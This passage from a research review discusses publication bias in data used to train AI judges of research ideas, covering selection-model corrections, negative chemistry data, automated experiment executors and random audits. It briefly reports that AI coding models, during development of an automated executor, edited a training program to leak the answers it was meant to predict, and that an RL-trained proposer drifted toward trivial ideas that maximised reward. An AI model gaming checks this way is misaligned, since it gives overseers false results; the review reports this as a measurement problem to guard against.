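Chauhan calculates the index in two inconsistent ways. Chauhan first defines it as the product of the three factors, which is 2.18. A later calculation for psychology also multiplies by the null result gap, the 0.56 difference between the field's apparent and actual success rates, to get 1.22. The first number would be a growth factor and the second the size of the gap after that growth, but both have the same name and symbol.

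The gap also can't grow much. Even if a system presented every published hypothesis in psychology as successful, the gap would rise only from 56 points to 64, because 36% of those hypotheses replicate. Chauhan says the index isn't a probability and that a value above one means the system is saturated, but then it is unclear what a doubling would mean.

A more coherent version would apply the factors to the odds of success, as the formula for selection ratios does. This would raise the apparent success rate in psychology from 92% to 96%. In a field where half of papers report success, it would raise the rate to 69%. By this calculation, automated systems would do the most additional damage in fields whose literature is still fairly balanced.

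Even a well-measured index of this kind would miss unpublished failures, because the null result gap covers only published hypotheses. Chauhan acknowledges that the factors are rough estimates and calls for direct measurements. The claim that biases double depends on these estimates, unlike the more general argument that biases can accumulate from step to step.

### When the loop corrects itself

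Feedback can also reduce a judge's bias. If a lab runs an idea because the judge overrated it, the failure becomes a new training example that counters that mistake.

In the earlier example, type A ideas work 30% of the time and type B ideas 20%, but selective publication makes the rates look like 46% and 71%. A lab that trusts the judge runs only type B ideas. If it trains the next judge on published results alone, type B's success rate in the data will stay at 71%, and the judge will keep favoring type B. If the lab instead records every run and trains the judge on those results too, the judge can correct itself. With 100 published results for type B at the start and equal weight for new results, type B's apparent success rate will fall below type A's 46% after about 100 runs. The judge will then switch to type A, which works more often. The lab could make this happen sooner by giving its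 own complete records more weight than published results.

For this to happen, the lab has to keep every outcome, including crashed runs and abandoned projects, and fix the baseline and main measure before seeing the results. Otherwise, the lab's own choices will filter the new labels in the way Luo and colleagues observed. When the lab picks a winner from several runs, it should test it again on new data, since *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the highest measured result tends to be too high.

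The correction works only for ideas that the judge overrates. If the literature had made type A appear to work 10% of the time, the judge would have scored type B higher, at 20%, and the lab would never have run type A. To find such mistakes, the lab must sometimes run ideas that the judge rejects, preferably chosen at random.

Fresh results also have to arrive before training moves the generator too far. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds and training a new reward model on fresh labels in each. Under simplifying assumptions, the final true score rises by an amount proportional to log k. The new labels help by correcting the reward model on unfamiliar outputs. They don't reduce the shortfall caused by ordinary noise, so a lab that collects them regularly should still expect the winners to fall short of their scores.

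Running every idea would be impractical for a system like Scientific Thinker. If it wrote eight ideas for each of its 4,000 training papers, running them all at 65 chip-hours each would take about two million chip-hours. Running a random 100 would take 6,500 and would be enough to show whether the ideas succeed about as often as the judge predicts. A lab could repeat this check after each round of training and stop if the judge's scores kept rising while the success rate did not.

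## Statistical corrections for publication bias and whether they carry over

A developer who has only published results might hope to correct for the missing failures. Statisticians have worked on such corrections for more than 40 years, mostly for meta-analysis, which pools many studies into one estimate. An ordinary meta-analysis averages the published effects, giving more weight to precise studies. If journals mostly print favourable results, this average will be too high however many studies it includes. The corrections use traces that this selection leaves in the published results to estimate what is missing.

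### Selection models

A selection model describes how true effects vary between studies and how a study's chance of publication depends on its result. Larry Hedges developed early versions in the 1980s and 1990s. In a common version, the chance of publication jumps at the threshold for statistical significance, and the analyst estimates the size of the jump together with the average effect.

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, give the likelihood of a published result x when the true effect is θ:

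f(x | θ, published) = p(x) × f(x | θ) / E[p(X) | θ]

Here f(x | θ) is the probability density of the result without selection, and p(x) is the chance that a study with result x is published. The denominator is the average chance of publication for studies of an effect of size θ. As in the selection formula, only the ratios between values of p(x) matter.

In Andrews and Kasy's running example, a journal publishes every significant result and one in ten of the others. Suppose it publishes an estimate 2.5 standard errors above zero. If the journal published everything, this estimate would be 2.7 times as probable under a true effect of 3 standard errors as under a true effect of 1. But a study of the larger effect has an 87% chance of publication, and a study of the smaller one only 25%. Dividing each probability by the matching chance of publication gives the estimate's probability among published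 studies, which is 1.3 times as high for the smaller effect as for the larger. This is because studies of small effects are seldom published, but those that are have often had a lucky result of about this size.

Correcting an average is simpler if the selection ratio is known. Suppose a literature contains ten significant results averaging 0.5 and two null results averaging 0.1, all equally precise. The plain average is 0.43. If significant results are five times as likely to be published, each null result should count five times:

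(10 × 0.5 + 5 × 2 × 0.1) / (10 + 5 × 2) = 0.30

Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, explain this reweighting and its worst case, in which significant results are infinitely more likely to be published than null results. Only the null results then count towards the average, which falls to 0.1. Both calculations assume that the published null results are typical of all null results.

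Andrews and Kasy show two ways to estimate the selection ratio. The first uses exact replications of the original studies. Without selection, a significant original with a null replication should be as common as a null original with a significant replication. If a literature has 30 pairs of the first kind and 3 of the second, the ratio is 10. The second method compares precise studies with noisy ones, assuming that a study's precision is unrelated to the true effect it measures. Without selection, both groups should have the same average, with the noisy results more spread out. If small effects are missing among the noisy studies, selection has probably removed them.

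The estimated ratios vary widely. In 18 laboratory experiments in economics, significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones. In psychology, they were over 100 times as likely to be published as results that missed even the looser 10% threshold. For studies of minimum wages and employment, the ratio was only about three. For studies of deworming and children's weight, the estimate suggested that null results were more likely to be published, but it was too noisy to mean much.

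Some selection can't be detected from the published results. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) considers a journal whose chance of publishing a result equals the probability, given that result, that the true effect is large. The published results then look exactly like honest reports from a field with different true effects, even to someone who knows every study's standard error.

### Funnel plots, p-values and averaging over models

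A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, the imprecise studies scatter widely but evenly around the average, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If one side of the wide end is empty, small studies with disappointing results may be missing. The trim-and-fill method adds imaginary studies to restore the symmetry.

PET-PEESE instead fits a line or curve to the relationship between effects and standard errors, and estimates the effect that a study with a standard error of zero would find. Like trim and fill, it assumes that small studies report larger effects because of selection, but they may also do so because they use stronger treatments or different participants. PET-PEESE can be very unstable when there are ten or fewer studies, or when the true effects differ a lot between studies.

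P-curve and z-curve use only the significant results. If an effect is zero, significant p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas a real effect produces more very small ones. P-curve estimates the effect from this shape. Z-curve estimates how often the studies would have found significant results before selection. Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, gives an example with 100 studies that each have a 50% chance of significance. If half of the 50 null results go unpublished, 50 of the 75 published studies (67%) are significant, and z-curve is designed to recover the original 50%. Both methods assume that all significant results are equally publishable. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) relies on a similar assumption and describes it as strong.

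Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) combines several models instead of relying on one method. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*, use 36 models that make different assumptions about whether there is an effect, whether it varies across studies, and how selection works. Models that predicted the data better get more weight.

Their test case shows how much the choice of models matters. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. Under an early version of RoBMA with only two selection rules, the data were 98 times as probable if the effect was real as if it was not. Both rules treated significant results in either direction as equally publishable. Adding four rules that favoured results in the expected direction cut the factor to 1.9. With all 36 models, the data were about twice as probable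 if people could not sense the future. RoBMA's results therefore still depend on someone having thought to include the right kind of selection rule.

### How well the corrections work

In the best-known test of these corrections, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) matched 15 psychology meta-analyses with large replications that were published regardless of their results. Effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large on average as in the replications. Correcting the meta-analyses with trim and fill, a selection model or PET-PEESE did not substantially improve the agreement.

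Bartoš, Maier and colleagues repeated the test with more methods. The table gives each method's average effect as a multiple of the replications' average, and its typical error (the root mean squared error, in standard deviations):

| Method | Average effect relative to replications | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.6 | 0.31 |
| P-curve | 2.4 | 0.29 |
| Trim and fill | 2.3 | 0.26 |
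| Three-parameter selection model | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| RoBMA | 1.2 | 0.16 |

PET-PEESE removed most of the average exaggeration, but its individual estimates were about as far off as the selection model's. RoBMA did best overall, in a test that its own developers ran. In 12 of the 15 cases, its results were inconclusive about whether there was an effect, which may accurately reflect the evidence.

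Even a perfect correction might not have matched the replications. Lewis and colleagues applied their worst-case calculation to 13 of the meta-analyses, and in eight of them the average effect among the null results alone was still larger than the effect in the replication. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from real differences between the studies, such as materials that the original researchers had adapted to their participants. Lewis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.72 between the uncorrected estimates and the replications. This is encouraging for anyone who only needs to rank ideas, although with 15 effects the true correlation could be much lower.

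Simulations avoid the problem of real differences because the researcher knows the true effect. Carter and colleagues compared many methods with simulations in 2019 and found that none worked well under all conditions. They advised researchers to report several corrections and consider when each one fails. Their comparison was unusually neutral. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) point out in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* that people who invent a correction usually also design the simulation that tests it, much as machine learning researchers choose their own benchmarks.

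Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe therefore built a shared benchmark from earlier simulations. In its October 2026 version, nearly all the methods found effects where none existed so often that a significant corrected result was weak evidence of a real effect. The exception was RoBMA, which Bartoš helped develop. A newer method related to p-curve behaved erratically when a simulated literature contained few or no null results.

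Even measuring publication bias is hard. In simulations by Schimmack, tests for it often missed it even with 1,000 studies if the true effects varied. The 95% confidence intervals from selection models contained the true amount of bias only about half the time. Intervals from z-curve were as reliable as they should be, though Schimmack helped develop that method.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, assume a selection ratio based on research into many other meta-analyses instead of estimating it from the literature they want to correct. They then reweight the studies as in the earlier example. In simulations and in two large replication projects on infants, this reduced the tendency to forecast effects that were too large. It also made the forecast intervals more reliable, though in one of the two projects the intervals still missed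 the actual results too often. They recommend such a correction as the default.

### What machine learning papers leave out

Most of these methods need a standard error for every result. Many machine learning papers don't provide one, and Christodoulou and colleagues found that few medical imaging papers tested whether their gains were significant. An outsider can sometimes make a rough estimate. For example, an accuracy of 80% on 500 test images has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points from the choice of images alone. But this estimate leaves out the variation between random seeds, which nobody can work out from a single score.

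The field also has no fixed threshold like p < 0.05. A selection model could assume that the chance of publication jumps at zero gain, where a new method starts to beat its baseline. However, reviewers may expect a certain margin or a new record, and those standards differ between topics and change every year. If the chance of publication instead rises smoothly with the size of the gain, the model has no jump to estimate.

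Precision is also probably related to the true effect. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the advantage of new optimisers shrank as models grew, and large models are too expensive to train with many seeds. The noisiest comparisons may therefore have the smallest true gains. Publication bias makes noisy studies report the largest gains, so the two patterns would partly cancel and PET-PEESE would underestimate the bias.

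Corrections based on replications carry over better. Someone could repeat a random sample of published comparisons with new seeds and new test data, and count how often wins turn into losses. This wouldn't expose a weak baseline, because the repetition would use the same one. A precise estimate would also take a fair number of replications. From 18 replicated economics experiments, Andrews and Kasy estimated that null results were 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The selection ratio, meaning how many times as likely a significant result is to be published as a null one, could thus plausibly be as low as 12, and the data don't give it a clear upper limit.

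Papers that report many benchmarks are a smaller problem. Standard methods treat results as independent, but *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis* extends RoBMA to studies that contribute several related results.

### Subtracting the selection ratio from a judge's scores

No published study seems to have tried any of these corrections on an idea judge, so the rest of this section relies on arithmetic and argument about what would probably happen if someone did.

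The simplest correction leaves the judge's training alone. The selection formula adds the logarithm of the selection ratio to an idea's log-odds of success, so a developer can subtract it again, which amounts to dividing the odds by the ratio. The result depends heavily on which ratio the developer chooses:

| Judge's prediction | Corrected, ratio 3 | Corrected, ratio 10 | Corrected, ratio 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
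| 50% | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 71% | 45% | 20% | 8% |
| 90% | 75% | 47% | 23% |
| 98% | 94% | 83% | 62% |

These ratios are well within the range that Andrews and Kasy found across four literatures, and nobody knows where machine learning falls in that range. A developer could follow Li, Tan and colleagues and show the prediction under several assumed ratios. An idea that still looks promising at a ratio of 30 is probably worth running. For most ideas, the predictions would vary too much to show whether the idea is worth running, and the developer would need a random audit of real outcomes to narrow them.

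When a judge compares two new proposals, the correction changes nothing if the ratio of published wins to published losses is adjusted equally for both, because the adjustment cancels out. The correction matters when one option is a new idea and the other is its baseline. If authors are ten times as likely to publish a win as a loss, the judge must give the new idea at least a 91% chance before the corrected prediction favours it. To apply the correction, the developer has to know which idea the judge is treating as the authors' own.

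Dividing every idea's odds by the same ratio also can't fix a ranking that selection has reversed. In the earlier example, selection made type B ideas look better than type A ideas, even though type A ideas work more often, and type B would stay ahead after the division. Dividing by each type's own ratio restores the right order, but the developer then needs a separate estimate for every type of idea.

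### Weighting examples by their chance of publication

A developer can instead correct the training data through inverse-probability weighting, which weights each example by one divided by its chance of publication. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, researchers published 120 successes and 48 failures. If each published failure counts ten times as much as a success, the weighted success rate is 120 / (120 + 480), or 20%, which is the true rate.

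One advantage of weighting over subtracting the ratio afterwards is that a model too simple to learn the true pattern will fit the whole population of ideas as well as it can, whereas an unweighted model fits the published part. But weighting adds noise. The 168 weighted papers carry about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones, because much of the total weight falls on 48 failures. Weighting also doesn't correct for a failure presented as a success, because it gets a success's low weight.

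Dahl comes closest to proposing a statistical correction for research ideas. Dahl says that reconstructing what researchers originally thought of would require giving large weights to the kinds of ideas that rarely get published. But nobody has observed how likely each kind is to be published, so Dahl doesn't calculate any weights.

Even exact probabilities are not enough if some kinds of failure are never published. Suppose the 1,000 ideas consist of 500 new training methods and 500 small tweaks, and 100 of each kind succeed. Researchers publish 60 successes of each kind. They also publish 48 of the 400 failed training methods, but none of the 400 failed tweaks, since nobody would write a paper about one.

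| Apparent success rate | Training methods | Tweaks | All ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Published papers, unweighted | 56% | 100% | 71% |
| Failures weighted by the average ratio (10) | 11% | 100% | 20% |
| Failures weighted by each kind's own ratio | 20% | 100% | 33% |

Weighting cannot correct for the missing failed tweaks, because the data contain no examples of them to weight. Using the average ratio is particularly misleading because it gets the overall success rate exactly right, so a developer who checked only that number would think the correction had worked. But it widens the false gap between the two kinds of idea from 44 points to 89, so the judge will prefer tweaks even more strongly than before. Andrews and Kasy's correction has a similar limit, since it requires every possible result to have some chance of publication.

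### Treating unpublished ideas as unlabelled

The developer could also stop relying on published failures, instead treating published successes as positive examples and all other ideas as unlabelled, since some of them work too. If every working idea has the same chance c of being published, Elkan and Noto's result applies, and dividing the judge's scores by c gives the true probabilities.

This requires a collection of ideas that researchers had but didn't publish as successes. Dahl suggests drawing on the "idea graveyard", his term for rejected submissions, abandoned drafts and unfunded proposals. Rejected submissions to some conferences are public, but they leave out most null results, which Franco and colleagues found are dropped before submission. AI-generated proposals are easy to collect, but they may differ from human ideas in ways that let the judge tell the two apart without learning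 anything about success.

Estimating c is also harder for research ideas than for proteins. A common method estimates c as the model's average score over known positives. This works if an example's description determines whether it is positive, but an idea's description never determines whether the idea will succeed. If every idea has a 20% chance of success and 60% of successes are published, the judge will learn to score every idea at 12%. Its average score over known successes will also be 12%, so the method would estimate c as 12% instead of 60%. Dividing the scores by that estimate would give every idea a 100% chance of success.

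### Giving weak evidence less weight

Meta-analysts give imprecise studies less weight, and a developer could do the same with results based on few seeds. Suppose method A beats method B by one point, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. With one run of each and no other information, A has about a 76% chance of really being better. With ten runs of each, the chance is about 99%. The developer could train the judge to predict these probabilities instead of treating both results as certain wins. This is probably the easiest correction to adopt, although it needs an estimate of seed variation, and it fails if researchers ran ten seeds and reported only the best.

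Weak baselines are a different problem because the errors they cause mostly favour the new method. Halving the weight of every comparison with a weak baseline does not reduce this bias if there are no fair comparisons. In McGreivy and Hakim's review of equation solvers, dropping the 62 wins against weak or possibly weak baselines cuts the share of articles in which machine learning wins from 93% to 70% (14 of 20). That correction is large, but it discards three-quarters of the data, and the remaining 20 articles were still selected for publication.

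Identifying the weak baselines also required experts. A developer with thousands of papers would want to use a language model instead, but the one Luo and colleagues tested did no better than chance at spotting flawed projects when it wasn't given their logs and code. The developer might therefore have to limit the training set to papers that release both.

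## Collecting outcomes before they are filtered

A developer who corrects for publication bias has to guess how many failures went unpublished and what they were like. The alternative is to record every outcome before anyone decides what to publish. Chemistry has some of the best evidence on whether this helps, because laboratory notebooks and screening robots already record failed reactions.

### Failed reactions as training data

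In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested whether failed reactions could help a language model predict what a reaction will produce. Their model had already learned from about 396,000 reactions in US patents, which mostly record successes. They then specialised it in a narrow group of reactions that attach an atom such as bromine to a particular position on a ring-shaped molecule.

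The team compared two ways to train the model. One was ordinary fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate successful reactions. The other also used 748 failed reactions. For this method, the team trained a small classifier to tell successes from failures, then used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

| Successful reactions available | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning with failures |
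|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

Failures partly substituted for successes when successes were scarce. With only 22 successes, fine-tuning didn't improve the model, while the failures added almost four points. Another 198 successes added nearly 14 points to fine-tuning, which then came out ahead.

The study is weaker evidence for recording real failures than it may seem. The team created its 748 failures artificially, by moving the atom to a wrong position. Lee cites the study as a sign that failed reactions are informative because each attempt rests on background knowledge, but no chemist had attempted these reactions. The team also changed the training method and the data together, so the failures may not explain all of the improvement. Toniato and colleagues measured accuracy only on successful reactions, which doesn't show whether the model could recognise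 a reaction that would fail.

They also tried real screening data, counting a yield of 1% or less as a failure. When successes were scarce, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.4% on the data they used to choose settings, and from 42.7% to 44.1% on the test set.

In *Probing the chemical ‘reactome’ with high-throughput experimentation data*, King-Smith, Berritt and colleagues (2024) released more than 39,000 reactions from the drug company Pfizer, collected over ten years, and analysed which reagents worked best. They then deleted every reaction with zero yield to imitate the published literature. As expected, the worst reagents disappeared from the results, but so did some of the best, probably because the analysis compares reagents with one another and a good reagent stands out less when the failures of other reagents are removed.

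### What chemists choose to try

Recording failed experiments doesn't help with experiments that nobody tried. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied crystals that chemists grow with the help of organic molecules called amines. Of the 415 amines in a public database of these crystals, the most popular 17% accounted for 79% of the structures. To find out whether the popular amines worked better, the team ran 548 experiments, trying about ten random recipes for each of 55 amines of similar cost. At least one recipe worked for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the popular amines showed no sign of being better.

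Jia and colleagues trained one set of simple models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones. The human-chosen reactions came from the group's own records and included the failures, so publication bias wasn't a factor. On 110 new random reactions with unfamiliar amines, the best model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the best model trained on random reactions. Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time.

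The model trained on human choices also predicted failure too often. It predicted failure for all 23 of the new reactions on which the two models disagreed, and it was wrong about 16 of them. The chemists had worked almost entirely at one level of acidity, so their records contained little about what else might work.

This comparison favoured the random data, because the team drew the test recipes in much the same way. In a follow-up, the team tested two amines for which each model had predicted successes that the other had not. The model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 attempts against 12 in 20. Human-chosen data may be good enough for a lab that stays close to familiar recipes. Schrier and Norquist, who co-wrote the study, add in their retrospective, *Rolling the dice again*, that random choice is better than relying on people but isn't the best way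 to collect training data.

### Popular conditions and better conditions

A model trained on published reactions may learn what chemists usually do instead of what works. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) tested this with more than 10,000 published Suzuki couplings, a common type of reaction for joining two molecules. They trained models to predict which solvent and base the chemists had used, and compared them with a simple rule that always picked the most popular option.

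The rule predicted the right type of base 77% of the time, compared with 81% for the best of Beker and colleagues' standard networks. The network had a clearer lead for solvents, 52% to 30%, but with three guesses each the gap shrank to 81% against 76%. Beker and colleagues conclude that the models offered little beyond popularity. That seems a bit harsh for the solvent predictions, but even their scores measured only agreement with chemists' habits.

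A more telling test used 316 pairs of published reactions. Both reactions in a pair started from the same two molecules under different conditions, and their yields differed by more than ten percentage points. The more popular conditions gave the higher yield in 44% of pairs. Three existing models picked the higher-yielding reaction in 35%, 47% and 51% of pairs, so none was clearly better than chance. Popularity may have done worse than chance because chemists have more reason to publish unusual conditions when they beat the usual ones.

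Beker and colleagues also tried Elkan and Noto's correction, which treats unreported conditions as unlabelled instead of as failures, but it didn't help. The corrected network picked the right solvent 42% of the time, compared with 46% for a simpler one.

Boser, Spies and Glorius (2026), in *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, had more success with a related method. They took screening data with every outcome recorded and hid the failures in a pool of unlabelled reactions. They then added some known successes to the pool and set a cutoff that few of those successes fell below. In a dataset of 3,955 reactions, 91% of the reactions below the cutoff were failures, and the method found 66% of the hidden failures. The method requires a pool that contains the failures, which chemists can build by listing every combination of a set of reagents,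 but nobody can list every research idea.

### From reactions to research ideas

Two lessons from chemistry should apply to idea judges. Developers need results for some ideas that researchers wouldn't normally choose, as well as failed results from the ideas they did choose. Developers should also compare every judge with a rule based on popularity or novelty, and test how well both predict which option worked better, rather than which one people used.

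Other parts of the chemistry work are harder to copy. Jia and colleagues could create a random recipe by drawing numbers for acidity and quantity, but research ideas can't be drawn from a range of numbers. Toniato and colleagues could make a reaction certain to fail by moving an atom, and there is no known rule for doing the same to a good research idea. A reaction's recipe also specifies most of the experiment, while a paragraph about a new training method leaves many choices to the person or system that writes the code. A bad result may therefore be due more to the code than to the method.

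### A machine that carries out ideas

Testing ideas by hand is slow, but AI systems can now do much of the work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated executor that takes an idea in plain language and returns a score. A language model writes ten versions of the code change in parallel and revises any that don't fit into the existing program, up to twice each. The system takes the first version that fits, waits for free processors, runs the experiment and stores the results with the idea and the code.

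The team gave the executor two tasks. One was to improve a standard reinforcement learning method, GRPO, for teaching mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The other was to train a much smaller language model to a given standard in less time. Language models proposed the ideas in rounds of 50 for the first task and 80 for the second. After the first round, some proposals were variants of ideas that had beaten the baseline and the rest were new, with the share of variants rising over time. The table shows the best results after ten rounds:

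| Task | Baseline | Best idea found | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Faster training (minutes) | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human result in mathematics came from a student in a Stanford course that had assigned the same problem, and the training record came from a public competition.

The 21-point gain in mathematics is too large to be luck, even though it was the best of 500 ideas from that model. But it came from replacing GRPO with a simpler method and tuning the settings carefully, and Si and colleagues count it as a tuning idea, not a new algorithm. Part of the gain may reflect a poorly tuned baseline, a problem in many published comparisons that executing ideas and recording the results doesn't fix.

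The full records also include the disappointing ideas. In mathematics, the ideas that ran successfully averaged between 44% and 48% accuracy, depending on the model that proposed them and the type of idea. So the average idea was about as good as the baseline or slightly worse, which readers could not tell from the 69.4% alone. The team has released its records, which should be useful for training judges.

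These records still aren't a random sample of ideas. The search produced 3,900 ideas across three models and both tasks, but only the first rounds' ideas, about 390, were independent of earlier results. Many of the later ones are variants of earlier ideas that did well. A judge trained on all of them would learn more about a few successful families of ideas than about everything else.

### Why the average rose but the best did not

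Si and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas, using the executor to provide the reward. Over 40 rounds of reinforcement learning on the mathematics task, the average score rose from 25% to 34%, but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend.

The model had learned to propose ideas that were easy to program. On the other task, 51 of its first 128 proposals were versions of two simple ideas, and after 68 rounds, 119 of 128 were. Its reasoning also became shorter. Early in training, the code for ideas that followed long reasoning had crashed more often, probably because those ideas were more complicated.

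The scoring encouraged trivial changes because an idea whose code failed got a zero. If an ambitious idea would reach 60% accuracy but the executor gets it to run only 42% of the time, its average reward is 25%. A trivial change that always runs and leaves accuracy at the baseline's 48% scores almost twice as much. The average reward can also rise without any idea getting better. If every working idea scored 45%, an increase from 56% to 76% in the share that ran would produce the whole rise from 25% to 34%.

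The reward pushed the model towards dull ideas even though it came from real experiments with every failure included, so publication bias was not the cause. A lab looking for one very good idea would also need to reward variety or unusually high scores. The team briefly tried penalising similar ideas, among other changes, but stopped after seeing no clear early gains.

### Broken code recorded as a bad idea

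The most serious problem with automated execution labels is that a good idea can be labeled a failure because it was badly programmed. Si and colleagues had two AI models implement the same ideas, all proposed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On the mathematics task, 84% of the ideas ran when Claude implemented them and 42% when GPT-5 did. If a crash counts as a failed idea, the label on at least four ideas in ten depended on which model wrote the code.

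Code can also run without correctly implementing the idea. Such errors can produce false successes too. During development, models several times edited the training program in a way that gave it access to the words it was supposed to predict. The team blocked this by changing how it tested the trained models.

Bansal and colleagues found that two different AI programmers usually got similar results from the same idea, which is some reassurance about the runs that finish. Better AI programmers should also reduce crashes, and the models in the study by Si and colleagues are already about a year old.

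A developer should store a crash as a separate outcome instead of as a score of zero. A second programmer could then retry the idea, and a reviewer could check whether the code matches the description. The right label depends on the judge's purpose. A crash is a failure if a lab wants to know what its own system can get working this week, but a missing result if the lab wants to know whether the idea is any good.

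Even a perfect implementation tests an idea at only one scale. A method that fails in a 25-minute experiment may still help a larger model, and one that succeeds may not. Si and colleagues didn't test whether their best ideas still worked on larger models or other datasets.

### A random audit

An auditor can measure a judge's errors without running every idea. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 ideas and a judge estimates each one's chance of success. The auditor saves the estimates, picks 400 ideas at random before anyone discards the weak ones, and runs all 400, including those the judge scored low.

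Before the first run, the auditor fixes the baseline, the amount of tuning, the number of random seeds and the gain that counts as a success. The people or systems that implement the ideas shouldn't see the judge's estimates, because they may work harder to rescue an idea they expect to succeed.

If 80 of the 400 ideas succeed, the estimated success rate is 20%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.039

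or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%. A judge whose estimates for these ideas averaged 50% would clearly be too optimistic. Halving the margin would take four times as many ideas.

The audit result also narrows the range of selection ratios to correct for. In the running example, 71% of published ideas succeed. If the true success rate were between 16% and 24%, the selection ratio would be between about 8 and 13, assuming the audited ideas resemble the ones that researchers try. Without an audit, a developer might have to consider ratios from 3 to 30.

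A simple random sample gives only a rough estimate of the success rate among the ideas the judge rates highest, which are usually the ones a lab wants to run. Only about 40 of the 400 sampled ideas would come from the judge's top tenth. If half of those succeeded, the margin of error for that group would be about 15 points. The auditor could instead take 200 ideas from the top tenth and 200 from the rest, and reweight them when estimating the overall rate. This cuts the margin for the top group to about 7 points and raises the overall margin only from 4 points to 5. The weights are exact because the auditor chose the sampling rates. Published results can't be reweighted exactly because nobody knows a failed study's chance of publication.

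The 200 ideas taken from the low-scored group show how often the judge rejects good ideas. If none of them succeeds, the success rate among low-scored ideas is probably below 1.5%, and the lab can discard such ideas and lose little. If 20 succeed, about one in ten of the ideas the judge rejects is good.

Crashes can add much more uncertainty than sampling error. Suppose 80 of the 400 ideas succeed, 256 run but fail, and 64 (16%) never run. The success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 36%, depending on how many of the 64 would have worked. If 58% of the ideas never ran, as happened when GPT-5 implemented Claude's ideas, the range would be 58 percentage points wide. An auditor with a limited budget may learn more by fixing broken code than by testing more ideas.

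The results apply only to the generator, tasks and scale that the auditor sampled. A lab that retrains its generator on the judge's scores needs a new sample, because the retrained generator will produce different ideas. The lab should also keep the 400 results out of the judge's training data as long as it wants to use them as a test.

### What an audit costs

The cost depends mostly on the size of the experiments and who runs them. The computing costs below are based on $3 per chip-hour and exclude the cost of writing the code. The labour figure excludes computing.

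| Method | Cost per idea | Cost of 400 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, small training run (8 chips for 25 minutes) | 3.3 chip-hours, about $10 | about $4,000 |
| Average experiment collected by Wang and colleagues | 65 chip-hours, about $195 | about $78,000 |
| Human researchers, as in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* | 103 hours of work, about $2,700 | about $1.1 million |

A university group could afford an automated audit of small experiments. An audit by human researchers would cost as much as a large research grant, although humans could test ideas that an automated system can't program. A sensible compromise would be to test all 400 ideas automatically and have researchers also test a random 40 of them, to see how often the automated result was wrong. The human tests would add about $108,000.

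### Registries, logs and archives

An audit produces hundreds of results, but training a judge takes thousands. Several existing kinds of record could supply that many. They differ in their coverage, people's reasons for contributing, and how reliable their results are.

| Source | Coverage | Incentive to include failures | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered reports | Few studies, chosen by their authors | Strong, because the journal accepts the plan | High, with peer review before the results |
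| Trial registries | Broad where registration is compulsory | Strong for plans, weaker for results | Main outcome named in advance |
| Experiment logs | Nearly everything that one lab ran | Easy to keep, little reason to share | Detailed if automatic, patchy if written by hand |
| Archives of null results | Whatever people volunteer | Weak | Varies widely |

Registered reports would make good training examples. In psychology, 44% of them report positive results, compared with 96% of standard papers, which suggests that they include many of the failures missing from standard papers. Their plans also describe each idea as it stood before anyone knew the result, unlike descriptions taken from finished papers. But there are few registered reports, and they may over-represent ideas that their authors already doubted.

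A registry covers more studies but doesn't always record how they ended, as the many unshared studies on the Open Science Framework show. An entry without a result is still useful because it shows that a study is missing. Machine learning could have a similar registry if shared computing centres asked for a short plan with each request for chips. The centres would then have a list of experiments made before the results were known, like the list of survey experiments that Franco and colleagues used.

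In machine learning, experiment logs are the most promising source of unfiltered outcomes because software can record each run automatically. Handwritten notebooks are less reliable. As Schrier and Norquist put it, "We observe less than we should, write down less than we observe". Bustillo and Rodrigues (2023), in *A focus on the use of real-world datasets for yield prediction*, describe a model that predicted reaction yields well on systematic screening data but surprisingly poorly on a drug company's historical records. However, *Global reactivity models are impactful in industrial synthesis applications* reports that a model trained on company notebooks could help chemists avoid failed reactions, and confirms this with new experiments.

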